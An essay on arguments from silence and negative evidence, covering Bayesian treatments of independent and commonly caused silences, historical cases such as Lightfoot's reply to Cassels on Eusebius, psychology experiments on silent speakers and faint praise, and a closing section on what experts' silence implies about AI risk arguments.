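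Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses this difference to explain why so many statisticians like the slogan, even wearing it on T-shirts. Investigators can all agree that an unsuccessful search for a fossil counts somewhat against the animal's existence, but unless they also agree on how much, they cannot tell whether the animal probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. On Strevens's reading, the slogan means that absence is not *objective* evidence, the kind whose strength investigators agree on, and so doesn't count in science.

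Wallach attributes this position to Strevens, but Strevens says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. He admits that the slogan has the extreme consequence that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against something's existence unless the search covered every place it could be. He thinks the reasoning behind the slogan deserves serious attention but may go "a little too far".

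For excavations it does go too far. Wallach points out that nearly all archaeologists accept that settled people leave plenty of durable rubbish and that a careful dig will usually find some of it, so they have few other ways to explain a dig that finds nothing. They don't have to agree on an exact detection rate. If they all put it at 0.8 or more and agree about strays, they all have to accept a ratio of at least 4.6. They can also measure detection rates, for instance by scattering marked objects over a field and counting how many the surveyors pick up. Historians have much less opportunity to test how reliably a past chronicler recorded events.

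*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* defends some arguments from absence even where a find was unlikely. Its example is the dispute over when plate tectonics, the movement of the plates of the Earth's outer shell, began. Blueschist, a rock that seems to form only where one plate slides beneath another, is missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics had not begun by then. Other geologists reply that older blueschist may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth may have destroyed it or never produced it. The paper argues that geologists should act as if Stern's hypothesis were true, because doing so leads them to investigate how such rocks form and how long they last. This is close to Duncan's idea that a silence can be a stepping-stone to better evidence.

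Stern's argument has clearly been useful in this way, but that is a reason to investigate his hypothesis, not to believe it. A geologist who gives the hypothesis a one in ten chance of being right can still work out what would follow from it and look for that. The absence of older blueschist will be strong evidence for Stern if this research shows that it would almost certainly have formed and survived, but very weak evidence if it turns out that blueschist rarely lasts a billion years.

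## Many silent sources, and one source's silence about another

When one silence is weak evidence, a historian may look for more silent sources. Richard Bentley, an English classicist, did this in 1699 to help prove that the letters attributed to Phalaris, a Sicilian tyrant of the sixth century BCE, were forgeries. Briggs (1883), in *The Argument E Silentio*, quotes his reasoning that if anyone had used or copied the letters in a thousand years, somebody would have mentioned them, since so many ancient writers had occasion to. Briggs also quotes the French scholar Du Pin, who thought a book doubtful if no ancient author cites it, and held that even slight further evidence against it was then enough to call it a forgery.

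Launoy had relied on the same idea, and his critics had replied that all the silent writers might have had no occasion to mention the fact. Whether several silent sources are stronger evidence than a single one depends largely on whether they would be silent for separate reasons or for the same reason.

### Silences with separate causes

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a historian doubts a story that a king had his brother murdered. A thousand private letters survive from the capital that year, and none mentions a murder. Most of the writers were concerned with money and marriages, so the historian thinks any one letter had only a 0.003 chance of mentioning the murder if it happened. One letter's silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.997, or about 1.003, which is practically no evidence against the murder.

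Write $p$ for the chance that a source would mention the fact if it were true, and $n$ for the number of sources. Each source is then silent with probability $1-p$. If the sources are independent, meaning that one writer's silence makes another's no more likely, these probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{all silent} \mid H) = (1-p)^n$$

If nobody would invent the story, all the sources are certain to be silent when the story is false, so the likelihood ratio is $1/(1-p)^n$. For the thousand letters, $0.997^{1000}$ is about 0.05, so the ratio is about 20. A historian who began at even odds should now be about 95% sure there was no murder. Many silences can together be good evidence even when each one alone is very weak evidence.

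But the result is very sensitive to $p$. If each letter had a 0.001 chance of mentioning the murder, the ratio would be only 2.7, and with a 0.005 chance it would be about 150. Nobody can tell such small probabilities apart by reading a few letters.

### Silences with a common cause

The independence assumption is also doubtful. The king's agents may have opened private letters, in which case everyone in the capital would have known better than to write about the murder. This would be a common cause of silence. Let $c$ be the chance that, if the murder happened, some common cause kept every writer silent. Otherwise the writers decide independently, as before. The probability that all of them are silent is then

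$$P(\text{all silent} \mid H) = c + (1-c)(1-p)^n$$

With $c$ at 0.3, this comes to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.335, and the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 3. More letters raise the ratio only slightly, because they shrink the second term towards zero but don't change $c$. The ratio can never exceed $1/c$. The table gives the ratio for different numbers of letters, with $p$ still at 0.003.

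| Chance of a common cause (c) | 100 letters | 1,000 letters | 10,000 letters | Upper limit (1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35 | 20 | 11 trillion | None |
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

No historian should believe the figure of 11 trillion, because nobody can be that sure that ten thousand people had no shared reason to keep quiet. A one in a hundred chance of such a reason reduces the figure to 100.

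Even a million more letters from the capital could not raise the combined ratio above 3.3, so the historian would do better to look for a source that the common cause could not have affected. Suppose a foreign ambassador wrote home in cipher and had a 0.8 chance of reporting the murder if it happened. His silence would have a ratio of 5 and would raise the combined ratio from about 3 to about 15. The historian can also check whether the letters mention the king's other crimes. If they do, fear of his agents is a less likely explanation for their silence about the murder, and $c$ should be lower.

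Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* gives a more general rule, for any kind of dependence. It multiplies the probability of the first silence by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose three chronicles would each mention a battle half the time. If they are independent, each silence doubles the odds against the battle, so all three multiply the odds by 8. If there is a 0.3 chance that a common cause would keep all three silent, the first silence multiplies the odds by 1.54, the second by 1.37 and the third by 1.23, or about 2.6 in total. The factors shrink because each silence makes the common cause more likely, which makes the next silence less surprising.

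Secular Frontier applies the rule to an argument by Peter Kirby against the story of Jesus's empty tomb. Kirby points out that no independent source outside the four canonical gospels mentions the tomb before Justin Martyr in the mid-second century. He concedes that perhaps no single writer had a particular reason to mention it, but thinks that perhaps one of them would have if they had all accepted the story. Secular Frontier rightly objects that "perhaps" is too weak, since the argument requires their joint silence to be less probable if the story is true than if it is false. It also suggests that the other writers left the tomb out because the gospels had already reported it. That would be a common cause of their silence, but it could not explain the silence of anyone who wrote before the gospels.

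Briggs describes a clearer case in the Hebrew Bible. Some scholars dated the Book of Job to the time of Moses or earlier because it does not refer to the law of Moses. Briggs replies that Proverbs, Ecclesiastes and the Song of Songs do not mention the covenant at Sinai or the sacred festivals either, although these books come from many centuries. Scholars class all four as wisdom literature, which is mostly about conduct. The shared genre probably explains the omissions, so they should not count as four independent pieces of evidence against an early covenant.

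Bentley's argument is less open to this objection. No censor or literary fashion could have affected every writer in the Greek and Roman world for a thousand years. It is also unlikely that the letters lay unread in a chest, which would explain everyone's silence, because papyrus rarely lasts that long outside a desert and someone would have had to keep copying them.

### Cassels, Lightfoot and the silence of Eusebius

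Sometimes the supposedly silent work is lost, and a historian infers its silence from a later writer who reports no mention of the subject in it. Papias's five books on the sayings of Jesus survive only in excerpts. Eusebius, a bishop and church historian of the early fourth century, had probably read all five. He reports what Papias wrote about Matthew and Mark, but nothing Papias wrote about the gospels of Luke or John. Cassels concluded that Papias did not know those two gospels, arguing that Eusebius would certainly have said so if Papias had shown any knowledge of them.

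Cassels made a similar argument in *Supernatural Religion* (1874) about Hegesippus, another second-century writer whose work is lost. Eusebius quoted Papias carefully even though he disparaged him. Cassels therefore thought Eusebius would hardly have failed to quote Hegesippus, whom he respected, if Hegesippus had written anything about the origin of the gospels.

J. B. Lightfoot, a Cambridge theologian, replied in 1875. As Milstead reports, he accused Cassels of assuming that a writer did not know a book merely because a second writer never reports that the first mentioned it. Lightfoot then tested this assumption by comparing the surviving works of early authors with what Eusebius reported about them.

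Eusebius left out much of what earlier writers quoted from scripture. Theophilus of Antioch quotes the opening of John's Gospel and names John. Eusebius does not mention this, though he reports that Theophilus used the Book of Revelation in another work. Irenaeus quotes Paul's letters more than two hundred times. Eusebius's account of the scriptures Irenaeus used omits all of these quotations but includes a single one from the *Shepherd of Hermas*, which did not enter the New Testament.

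Lightfoot explained the pattern by pointing to a plan that Eusebius had announced. Eusebius promised to record which early writers had used the disputed books, but for books that everyone accepted, he promised only to pass on what early writers had said *about* them, such as how they came to be written. Luke and John were accepted books, so the plan did not require him to record writers who merely quoted them.

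Lightfoot then drew the opposite conclusion to Cassels's. He argued that Eusebius would have listed the early writers who used John's Gospel if anyone had disputed it, so his silence about them is evidence in the Gospel's favour. Briggs called this a fine example of the argument from silence, and in 1889 a reviewer in The Spectator thought nothing could be more "neat and telling" than Lightfoot's retort.

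Eusebius's silence suggests, as Lightfoot concluded, that he knew of no serious dispute over John's Gospel. It is little evidence of whether Papias had read the Gospel, because under this plan Eusebius would not have reported a quotation from it anyway. The silence is about equally likely whether or not Papias had read it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The plan also has an awkward exception, because Eusebius reports that Papias used the first letters of Peter and John, which nobody disputed. Lightfoot argued that these belonged to a group containing some disputed letters, and that Eusebius treated the whole group alike. This fits what Eusebius did with other authors, but he never stated it as a rule, so Lightfoot had to infer it from the cases.

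Part of Cassels's argument is sound. If Papias had told a story about how John came to write his Gospel, Eusebius would quite likely have repeated it, as he repeated Papias's remarks about Matthew and Mark. Eusebius's silence is therefore some evidence that Papias told no such story, but it isn't strong evidence, because Eusebius left out Irenaeus's statement that John wrote to oppose a heretic named Cerinthus.

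Cassels used the silence about a third lost author, Dionysius of Corinth, in the same way. But the silences about Papias, Hegesippus and Dionysius are hardly stronger evidence together than one would be alone, because all three depend on what Eusebius chose to report. If his plan excluded ordinary quotations from accepted books, it would have produced all three silences even if the three men had quoted John constantly.

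### Milstead's six probabilities

Milstead used the work of Cassels and his critics to quantify the argument about Papias. His alleged fact, $H$, is that the gospels of Luke and John already had authority in Papias's day. Since the evidence had to pass through two authors, he used McGrew's three factors twice, once for each man. He first tried equal values for all six. At 0.95 each, the probability that $H$ is false rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. At 0.6 each, it rises only to about 0.512, since $0.6^6$ is about 0.047 and the probability is $1/(1+0.953)$. Milstead prints about 0.507, but the error does not affect his point that six fairly likely steps can leave a silence with almost no force.

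He then estimated each factor from the historical evidence, choosing values generous to Cassels:

| Step | Milstead's estimate |
|---|---|
| Papias noticed that the gospels had authority | 0.95 |
| Papias recorded it | 0.4 |
| Papias's record lasted until Eusebius's time | 1 |
| Eusebius noticed it | 0.95 |
| Eusebius recorded it | 0.4 |
| Eusebius's record lasted until today | 0.25 |

These multiply to about 0.036, so the silence raises the probability that $H$ is false only from 50% to about 51%. The recording figures are low because of the two authors' aims. Papias was collecting oral reports from older Christians, not material from written gospels, and Eusebius saw little need to prove the authority of books that nobody questioned.

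The last estimate is a mistake. Milstead multiplied a rough survival rate for ancient Greek documents by ten, but Cassels relied on the silence of Eusebius's *Church History*, which still exists, so the chance that a remark in it would have reached us is close to 1. With that correction, the product is about 0.14 and the probability that $H$ is false rises to about 54%, which still leaves Cassels's argument weak. If both men would almost certainly have recorded the fact, as he claimed, with a probability of 0.95 each, the result would have been about 84%. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what Papias and Eusebius were trying to write.

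### "If that were true, I would have heard of it by now"

In everyday life, people argue from silence without listing any sources. Someone who hears a rumour that the prime minister has resigned may reply that they would have heard of it by now. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg took this reply as the title of a chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He holds that it is reasonable when the speaker's community has good coverage, which is the degree to which a community would have found and passed on a fact of a given kind by now. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, give his names for five conditions, which amount to the following:

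1. *Source existence:* some person or institution in the community reports on such matters.
2. *Reliable coverage:* that source would find out the fact and report it.
3. *Sufficient interval:* there has been enough time for it to do so.
4. *Silence:* no report has reached the speaker.
5. *Receptivity:* the speaker would have come across a report if there had been one.

These are close to the historians' conditions, but they apply to a whole network instead of one author. The third condition fails an hour after an accident in a remote mine, and the fifth fails for someone who has spent a month without news. Pedersen and Kallestrup also accept Axel Gelfert's requirement that information spread beyond the source that first discovers it. A national news agency may depend on a global one, which depends on a reporter at the scene, so a break anywhere in the chain can silence everyone further along.

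The number of silent people is a poor guide to coverage. If forty friends all get their news from one paper, their silence adds little to the paper's own. But the paper's silence can be strong evidence by itself. If it had a 0.98 chance of reporting a resignation, its silence alone has a ratio of 50. A common cause of silence still limits the ratio. If there is a 10% chance that a ban would have kept the news out of every paper, the ratio falls to about 8.5, and reading more papers under the same ban can never raise it above 10.

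A source can give good coverage and still publish false reports. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive. Such errors make a source's reports much weaker evidence, but they weaken the evidence from its silence less, because an argument from silence mainly requires that the source not miss things.

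Douglas Walton reached a similar condition independently, as Wallach notes. Walton asks whether a body of information is closed, meaning that a search has been complete enough to treat anything missing from the information as false. If a railway's full published timetable lists no train at midnight, a passenger can conclude that none is due then. The timetable has to be complete only for trains on that line.

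Walton's idea also covers when people may properly stop arguing. Catherine Hundleby, in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of it, in which a hearer dismisses a surprising claim with very little discussion. But people can close a discussion before anyone has completed a search. A committee that stops taking evidence on Friday may have to decide without hearing an important witness who might have come forward on Monday.

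*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are good even when we could not expect to know the claim if it were true. The presumption of innocence seems to be an example. A court acquits someone when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even if a guilty person could easily have left no evidence. The prosecution's failure justifies the acquittal without making innocence more probable.

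### When an objection goes unanswered

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends coverage from news to objections. He is replying to Hrishikesh Joshi, who argues that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts answer objections, even bad ones. Levy points out that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the answer either. He thinks they can instead reason that if the objection were good, experts would have dealt with it by now. This requires three things to be true:

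1. Experts would have addressed the objection if it had been worth addressing.
2. They would have changed their minds if it had been good enough.
3. The layperson would have heard about the change.

The third condition often fails for obscure subjects. Levy imagines a video claiming that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, not between 1627 and 1600 BCE as researchers had concluded. A viewer who has heard nothing about a new date can't dismiss the video for that reason, because newspapers might not report such a change. Levy thinks coverage is much better for the main scientific claims behind public policy, but not for their exact figures. A layperson could easily miss a small revision to an estimate of global warming.

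Even where news travels well, the argument depends on experts being reliable, and Levy admits that laypeople may be unable to tell whether they can rely on them. Their reasons for dismissing a bad objection to good science may be the same when the objection is good and the science is bad. If a field's experts share a blind spot, it is a common cause of their silence, so the number of silent experts adds little evidence.

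Levy thinks an unanswered objection is probably not worth answering. Others see silence as a sign that an argument is strong, as some do when machine learning experts don't answer AI risk arguments. Lightfoot could choose between two opposite readings of Eusebius's silence because Eusebius had written down what he meant to record, but experts seldom publish rules for which objections they will answer.

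## Silence from people who have reasons to speak or not to speak

Even without a published rule, people can often guess what a speaker would like them to believe, and this affects what the speaker's silence shows. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, give the example of someone who accuses their partner of having an affair and gets no answer. The partner would presumably like to deny it, and has no reason not to if there is no affair. If there is one, denying it means lying, which many people are reluctant to do. Silence is therefore more likely if the accusation is true.

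Historians can reason the same way when a royal chronicler who would gladly have reported a victory doesn't mention one. Garraghan applies a strict version of this idea, requiring that leaving the fact out must have harmed the writer.

### How a motive turns silence into evidence

Young and colleagues express the idea as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that lets a listener reason back from what a speaker did to its likely causes. Someone asks the speaker directly whether a claim is true. The model then makes these assumptions:

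1. The speaker either knows the answer or has no opinion.
2. He strongly wants people to accept the claim, strongly wants them to reject it, or has no strong preference.
3. He is under a strong or a weak accuracy constraint, which is a pressure not to say what he believes false, such as a legal penalty or loss of reputation.
4. If he has no strong preference, he says what he believes, or nothing if he has no opinion.
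5. If he has a strong preference and the constraint is weak, he says whatever suits him.
6. If he has a strong preference and the constraint is strong, he says what suits him only if he believes it. Otherwise he says nothing.

In this model, a speaker who knows the answer stays silent only when he wants people to believe something he thinks is false but doesn't dare to say it. His silence is therefore evidence against whichever answer he wanted people to believe. A speaker who doesn't know the answer may be silent whatever the truth is, so any doubt about his expertise weakens the inference.

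The assumptions are simple enough to give a formula. Let $k$ be the chance that the speaker knows the answer, $b$ the chance that he has a strong preference, $f$ the chance that any preference he has is for the claim, and $a$ the chance that the accuracy constraint is strong. The chance that he is silent out of ignorance is $g = (1-k)(1-b+ba)$, because an ignorant speaker talks only if he has a strong preference and the constraint is weak. Then

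$$P(S \mid H) = kba(1-f) + g \qquad P(S \mid \neg H) = kbaf + g$$

The likelihood ratio of silence is the second divided by the first. The table applies the formula with $b$ at 0.8 and the claim at even odds, as Young and colleagues did in their simulations.

| Speaker | k | a | f | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of the claim after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably knows, probably wants the claim accepted, constraint probably strong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 32% |
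| The same, but the constraint is probably weak | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 36% |
| The same as the first, but he probably knows nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 47% |
| The same as the first, but nobody knows which answer he prefers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| The same as the first, but he probably wants the claim rejected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 68% |

The speaker's expertise affects the ratio much more than the accuracy constraint does. If the speaker certainly knows the answer, $g$ is zero and the ratio is $f/(1-f)$, which doesn't depend on the constraint. A weak constraint makes an expert's silence rarer, but when he does stay silent, the listener can infer that something stopped him from lying. The constraint affects the ratio only by changing the proportion of silences that come from experts rather than from people who know nothing.

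The model also treats each of its rules as certain, though a real politician may ignore a question because he dislikes the reporter or because his lawyers told him to. Young and colleagues accept that a reason such as ongoing legal proceedings must be represented separately in the network. If the reason would silence him whether or not the claim is true, it moves the ratio towards 1, as ignorance does.

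### A politician ignores a question

In their first study, Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to read eight short dialogues. In each, two characters discuss tax reforms in an unnamed country, where the government's senior economic officials have just received a private expert report on the results. One character says that a politician ignored a question about the report. The politician is either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question comes either in the country's Parliament, where lying is illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question is either whether the reforms have improved the nation's wealth, which the government would like to confirm, or whether they have worsened its debt, which it would like to deny.

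After each dialogue, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 what the other character ought to believe about the reforms. A separate group of 49 people supplied the starting probabilities without hearing about any silence. On average they gave the reforms a 46% chance of having succeeded. They rated the minister's expertise at 72 out of 100 and the junior member's at 45. They rated how constrained the minister was to be accurate at 67 in Parliament and 42 in the street.

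Young and colleagues ran each of the 49 sets of estimates through the network and compared the results with the main group's ratings. The predictions explained 98% of the variance in the average ratings for the eight dialogues and were typically off by less than two points. Participants thought success less likely when the politician ignored the question about wealth, and failure more likely when he ignored the question about debt. Both effects were larger for the minister and in Parliament, and expertise made more difference than the setting, as expected from the formula.

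The silence was fairly weak evidence on these estimates. Putting the average figures for the minister in Parliament into the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which lowers the chance of success from 46% to about 38%.

The 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it describes eight averages, each taken over hundreds of answers, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. An average drop of ten points could mean that everyone dropped ten points, or that half dropped twenty and the rest ignored the silence. Because no participant gave both the starting estimates and the final ratings, the study can't show whether anyone's conclusion followed from their own assumptions.

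Young and colleagues add that the ratings did not differ significantly from the predictions. That is an argument from missing evidence, and its strength depends on whether a comparison with only 49 sets of predictions would have detected a moderate difference.

### A colleague says nothing

The second study, which Young and colleagues ran before the first, gave a less clear result. In its scenarios, someone directly asks Keith whether his colleague Carl has done something wrong at work, such as embezzling money or faking illness to go on holiday, and Keith says nothing. Keith is either Carl's close friend or his enemy, and either works with him every day or rarely sees him. The question comes either at an official enquiry or at a company party. A programming error removed participants from the study at random points, leaving 939 ratings from 185 people instead of 1,696 from 212. The researchers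 had also registered their predictions using an earlier version of the model.

When Keith was Carl's friend, the ratings followed the model. Participants took Keith's silence as a sign of Carl's guilt, especially if Keith worked with Carl every day or was speaking at the enquiry. They thought Carl less likely to be guilty when Keith was his enemy, which the model also predicted. But the model predicted that an enemy's silence would help Carl most when Keith knew him well and was speaking at an official enquiry. Instead, it helped Carl more when Keith rarely saw him, and more at the party than at the enquiry.

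Young and colleagues suggest that participants expected Keith to keep quiet out of loyalty, since coworkers may punish someone who gets one of them into trouble. They think people would expect this loyalty more at a party, and more from someone who hardly knows Carl. But such loyalty would keep Keith quiet even if he believed Carl was guilty, so his silence should help Carl less in those cases. This may be why the researchers have not yet found a version of the model that includes loyalty and produces the observed ratings.

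Perhaps participants thought an enemy would readily accuse Carl at a party, where he wouldn't have to prove it, but might hesitate at an enquiry even if the accusation were true. If Carl were guilty, the enemy's silence would then be more surprising at the party than at the enquiry. That would explain the effect of the setting but not the effect of expertise. Given the lost data, it would be unwise to rely much on either explanation. The result does show that a penalty for speaking can deter true statements as well as false ones. Silence is informative in the way the model assumes only when the penalty is aimed at false statements.

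### Faint praise

A person can also say something but leave out the point that matters. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 Cardiff University students a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place, then read a reference and rated him again.

One group of students read a reference from the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his A-levels. It said only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart, and their ratings of him fell. Another group read the same words from a personal tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's praise for James's ability to analyse proofs and pick up new material, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings. So the first group's ratings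 fell because the teacher hadn't praised his mathematics, not because the students disliked punctuality.

Harris and colleagues allow for three possibilities: the referee says that James is good at maths, says that he isn't, or doesn't mention it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kind teacher would praise a good mathematician nine times in ten but criticise a poor one only twice in ten. The teacher then leaves out maths 10% of the time for a good mathematician and 80% of the time for a poor one, so the omission is eight times as likely if James is poor at maths. A blunt teacher who knows James equally well might praise a good mathematician and criticise a poor one equally often, nine times in ten. He would leave out maths 10% of the time in either case, so his omission is not evidence of James's ability.

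The experiment supports this account, though not strongly. The difference between the teacher's effect and the tutor's was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The students also estimated how likely their referee was to mention James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. Of the 62 who read only the weak reference and gave these estimates, 58 thought an omission more likely if James was a poor mathematician. Those 58 must have included most of the tutor's readers, yet the ratings from the tutor's readers did not reliably fall, perhaps because they thought an omission only slightly more likely.

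Across individuals, the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings that Bayes' rule predicted from their own estimates, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. That is far below 98%, but it is better evidence of how a person reasons, because it compares each student's conclusion with that student's own assumptions.

In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) measured how much individuals differ with a game that uses five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Two contestants can see the sticks, but a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. A six-inch stick is slightly longer than average, but if the contestant who wants the judge to think the sticks are long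 shows it, that contestant probably has nothing longer to show.

The 723 participants first said which stick they would expect each contestant to choose from an example set, and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, they rated the contestant's case 34.7 on average, where 50 is neutral, so the stick counted against the side it was meant to support. The average for everyone else was 50.1. If about two-thirds of those who saw a weak stick also belonged to the first group, the overall average would be about 40, which describes neither group. The eight averages in the study of the silent politician could also combine groups that responded differently.

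### Silence when nobody has asked

The politician and Keith both ignored a direct question, and James's referees were at least writing a reference, but most silent authors had no question to avoid. No surviving source records anyone asking Paul what he knew about John the Baptist, and an expert who has never written about AI risk arguments may not have been asked for an opinion.

In the model, an unbiased expert says what he believes, which is a reasonable assumption only if someone has asked him. If nobody asks, he may be as silent as everyone else. Take the speaker in the first row of the table, whose silence has a ratio of 2.1, and suppose he has only a one in ten chance of discussing the subject if nobody else raises it. When he does discuss it, he follows the same rules as before in deciding whether to speak about the claim. His silence is now about 93% likely if the claim is true and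 96% likely if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.03, so his silence lowers the probability of a claim that began at 50% to about 49%.

A direct question isn't always necessary, however. Suppose no journalist has asked a minister about a report on his reforms. If he would announce a finding of success nine times in ten and never announce a finding of failure, his silence is ten times as likely if the report found failure as if it found success. The silence of an author whom nobody asked must still meet the mention condition to count as evidence. A general motive to be thought right is not enough, since many people who hold an opinion never publish it.

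### Whether people's conclusions are right

Experiments on missing evidence predate the studies of silent speakers. Oaksford and Hahn found in 2004 that people judged arguments from missing evidence less convincing than arguments from positive evidence, but more convincing after fifty tests than after one. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the comparison with 73 participants and four new topics. On a scale from 0 to 10, positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much bigger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. But in some of the negative arguments, the source seems to have denied the claim instead of staying silent about it, for example by saying that privatising public transport is not beneficial.

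Their next experiment, with 72 students, did use omissions. Hahn and colleagues explain the idea with a staff picnic. If the organiser says that Smith hasn't declined, that means little when nobody has replied to the invitation, but a good deal when everyone has. The students judged similar inferences from a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a railway timetable. They gave an average of 6.16 out of 10 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was missing, but only 4.0 to the inference that a book was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was there. People evidently consider what a particular kind of record would normally mention.

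The tax reforms and James Driver are fictional, so nobody can check whether people rated the reforms' success or his maths ability correctly. A close fit to Bayes' rule shows at most that people's conclusions are consistent with their assumptions. Someone who wrongly assumes that a junior politician has read a secret report can follow the rule perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from his silence.

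In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) want a standard for how convincing an argument ought to be, so that psychologists can measure what people do against it. But Hahn and colleagues also used participants' ratings to supplement their own intuitions about which arguments are strong. It is reasonable to use ratings to support the standard or to show that people meet it, but the same ratings can't be used for both.

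We can check the ratings in the stick game if we assume that every length from one to nine inches is equally likely and that the contestant always shows the longest stick. If that stick is six inches long, the other four must total more than 19 inches for the average to exceed five, though none of them is longer than six. The chance of this is about 4%. Participants who expected the strongest evidence gave an average rating of 34.7, so their ratings moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough, unless many of them doubted that the contestant would really show the longest stick.

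Economists have studied a similar mistake about information that people can choose to disclose. Suppose equal numbers of restaurants have hygiene grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each can choose whether to display its grade. If customers assume that a restaurant with no grade on display is average, restaurants with grades 4 and 5 gain by displaying theirs. The remaining restaurants then average only 2, so those with grade 3 gain by displaying theirs, and then those with grade 2 do the same. In the end only restaurants with grade 1 display nothing, so customers should assume that any restaurant not displaying its grade has a 1.

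In practice people don't take the reasoning that far. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

Cinema audiences seem to make the same error when a studio doesn't let critics see a film before its release. Camerer and Lovallo note that such films tend to be worse than average. Yet Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found in *To Review or Not to Review?* that, among 1,303 widely released films, withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% more US box-office revenue and with disappointed fans. They warn that the films studios choose to withhold may differ in other ways that affect revenue.

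These results suggest that people often read too little into a silence when the silent party had something to hide and they know it had the information. They don't show that the same is true when the author may have known nothing or had no reason to raise the subject. Historians mostly face that harder case, and they get almost no feedback.

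## Do machine learning experts know the arguments they have not answered?

People who reason from the silence of machine learning experts about AI risk arguments face the same harder case, because nobody has asked most of these experts for a reply. They reason in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions. One starts from the lack of a good rebuttal:

1. If an AI risk argument had a decisive flaw, meaning an error that would defeat it if someone pointed it out, at least one machine learning expert would have found it by now.
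2. An expert who found it would have published it.
3. We would have come across the publication and recognised that it was right.
4. We have come across no sound rebuttal.
5. So the argument probably has no decisive flaw.

The other starts from the lack of warnings:

1. If advanced AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe, machine learning experts would know about it.
2. Experts who knew about it would warn everyone else.
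3. They have not warned us.
4. So advanced AI probably poses no serious risk.

In both lists, premise 1 is the knowledge condition and premise 2 is the mention condition. The first argument's conclusion is modest, because an argument without a decisive flaw can still be weak if it needs several premises that are each only fairly likely.

### What Karnofsky and Garfinkel inferred

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once held a view close to the second argument. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 while leading the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why he gave it up. From 2007 he knew of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warned that powerful AI might pursue goals that conflict with human values. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. Karnofsky took this as a sign that experts had strong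 counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them, though he didn't know what the counterarguments were. By 2012 he guessed that the main one was that future AI might be a "tool" that gives people information rather than an "agent" that acts on its own.

Karnofsky reasoned from missing endorsements, not missing warnings. He also assumed that experts who knew of a flaw might keep it to themselves, which contradicts premise 2 of the first argument.

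Karnofsky changed his mind mainly after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought similar arguments to a large audience. If experts had been holding back strong objections, they now had an occasion to raise them. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had been 70% sure strong objections existed, and that if they did, there was an 80% chance he would see a convincing one after the book came out. Seeing none should have cut his confidence that they existed to about 32%.

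Friends in machine learning also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. That undermined his old inference, because people can't hold back objections to arguments they have never heard. It also undermines the first argument, because those colleagues had not yet had a chance to look for a flaw.

Several things besides the lack of a refutation influenced Karnofsky's view of the arguments, including what he learned about machine learning. He came to think that no academic field had the expertise needed to judge these risks, because they combine technical and social questions. If he was right, machine learning experts are a doubtful source for the second argument, though they may still be the best people to spot an error in a technical premise.

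Ben Garfinkel (2018) said in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to supporters of effective altruism, that there had been "very little substantive written criticism" of the case that an AI accident could derail civilisation. Sceptical experts seldom wrote out, point by point, where they thought it went wrong. Garfinkel worried that a community without outside correction could drift into error, so he did not count the lack of criticism in the arguments' favour. For him they were more like the drug that nobody has checked for side effects. He added that many people in AI safety had their own unpublished reasons. Nobody can rebut an unpublished argument, so the lack of rebuttals is no evidence about those reasons.

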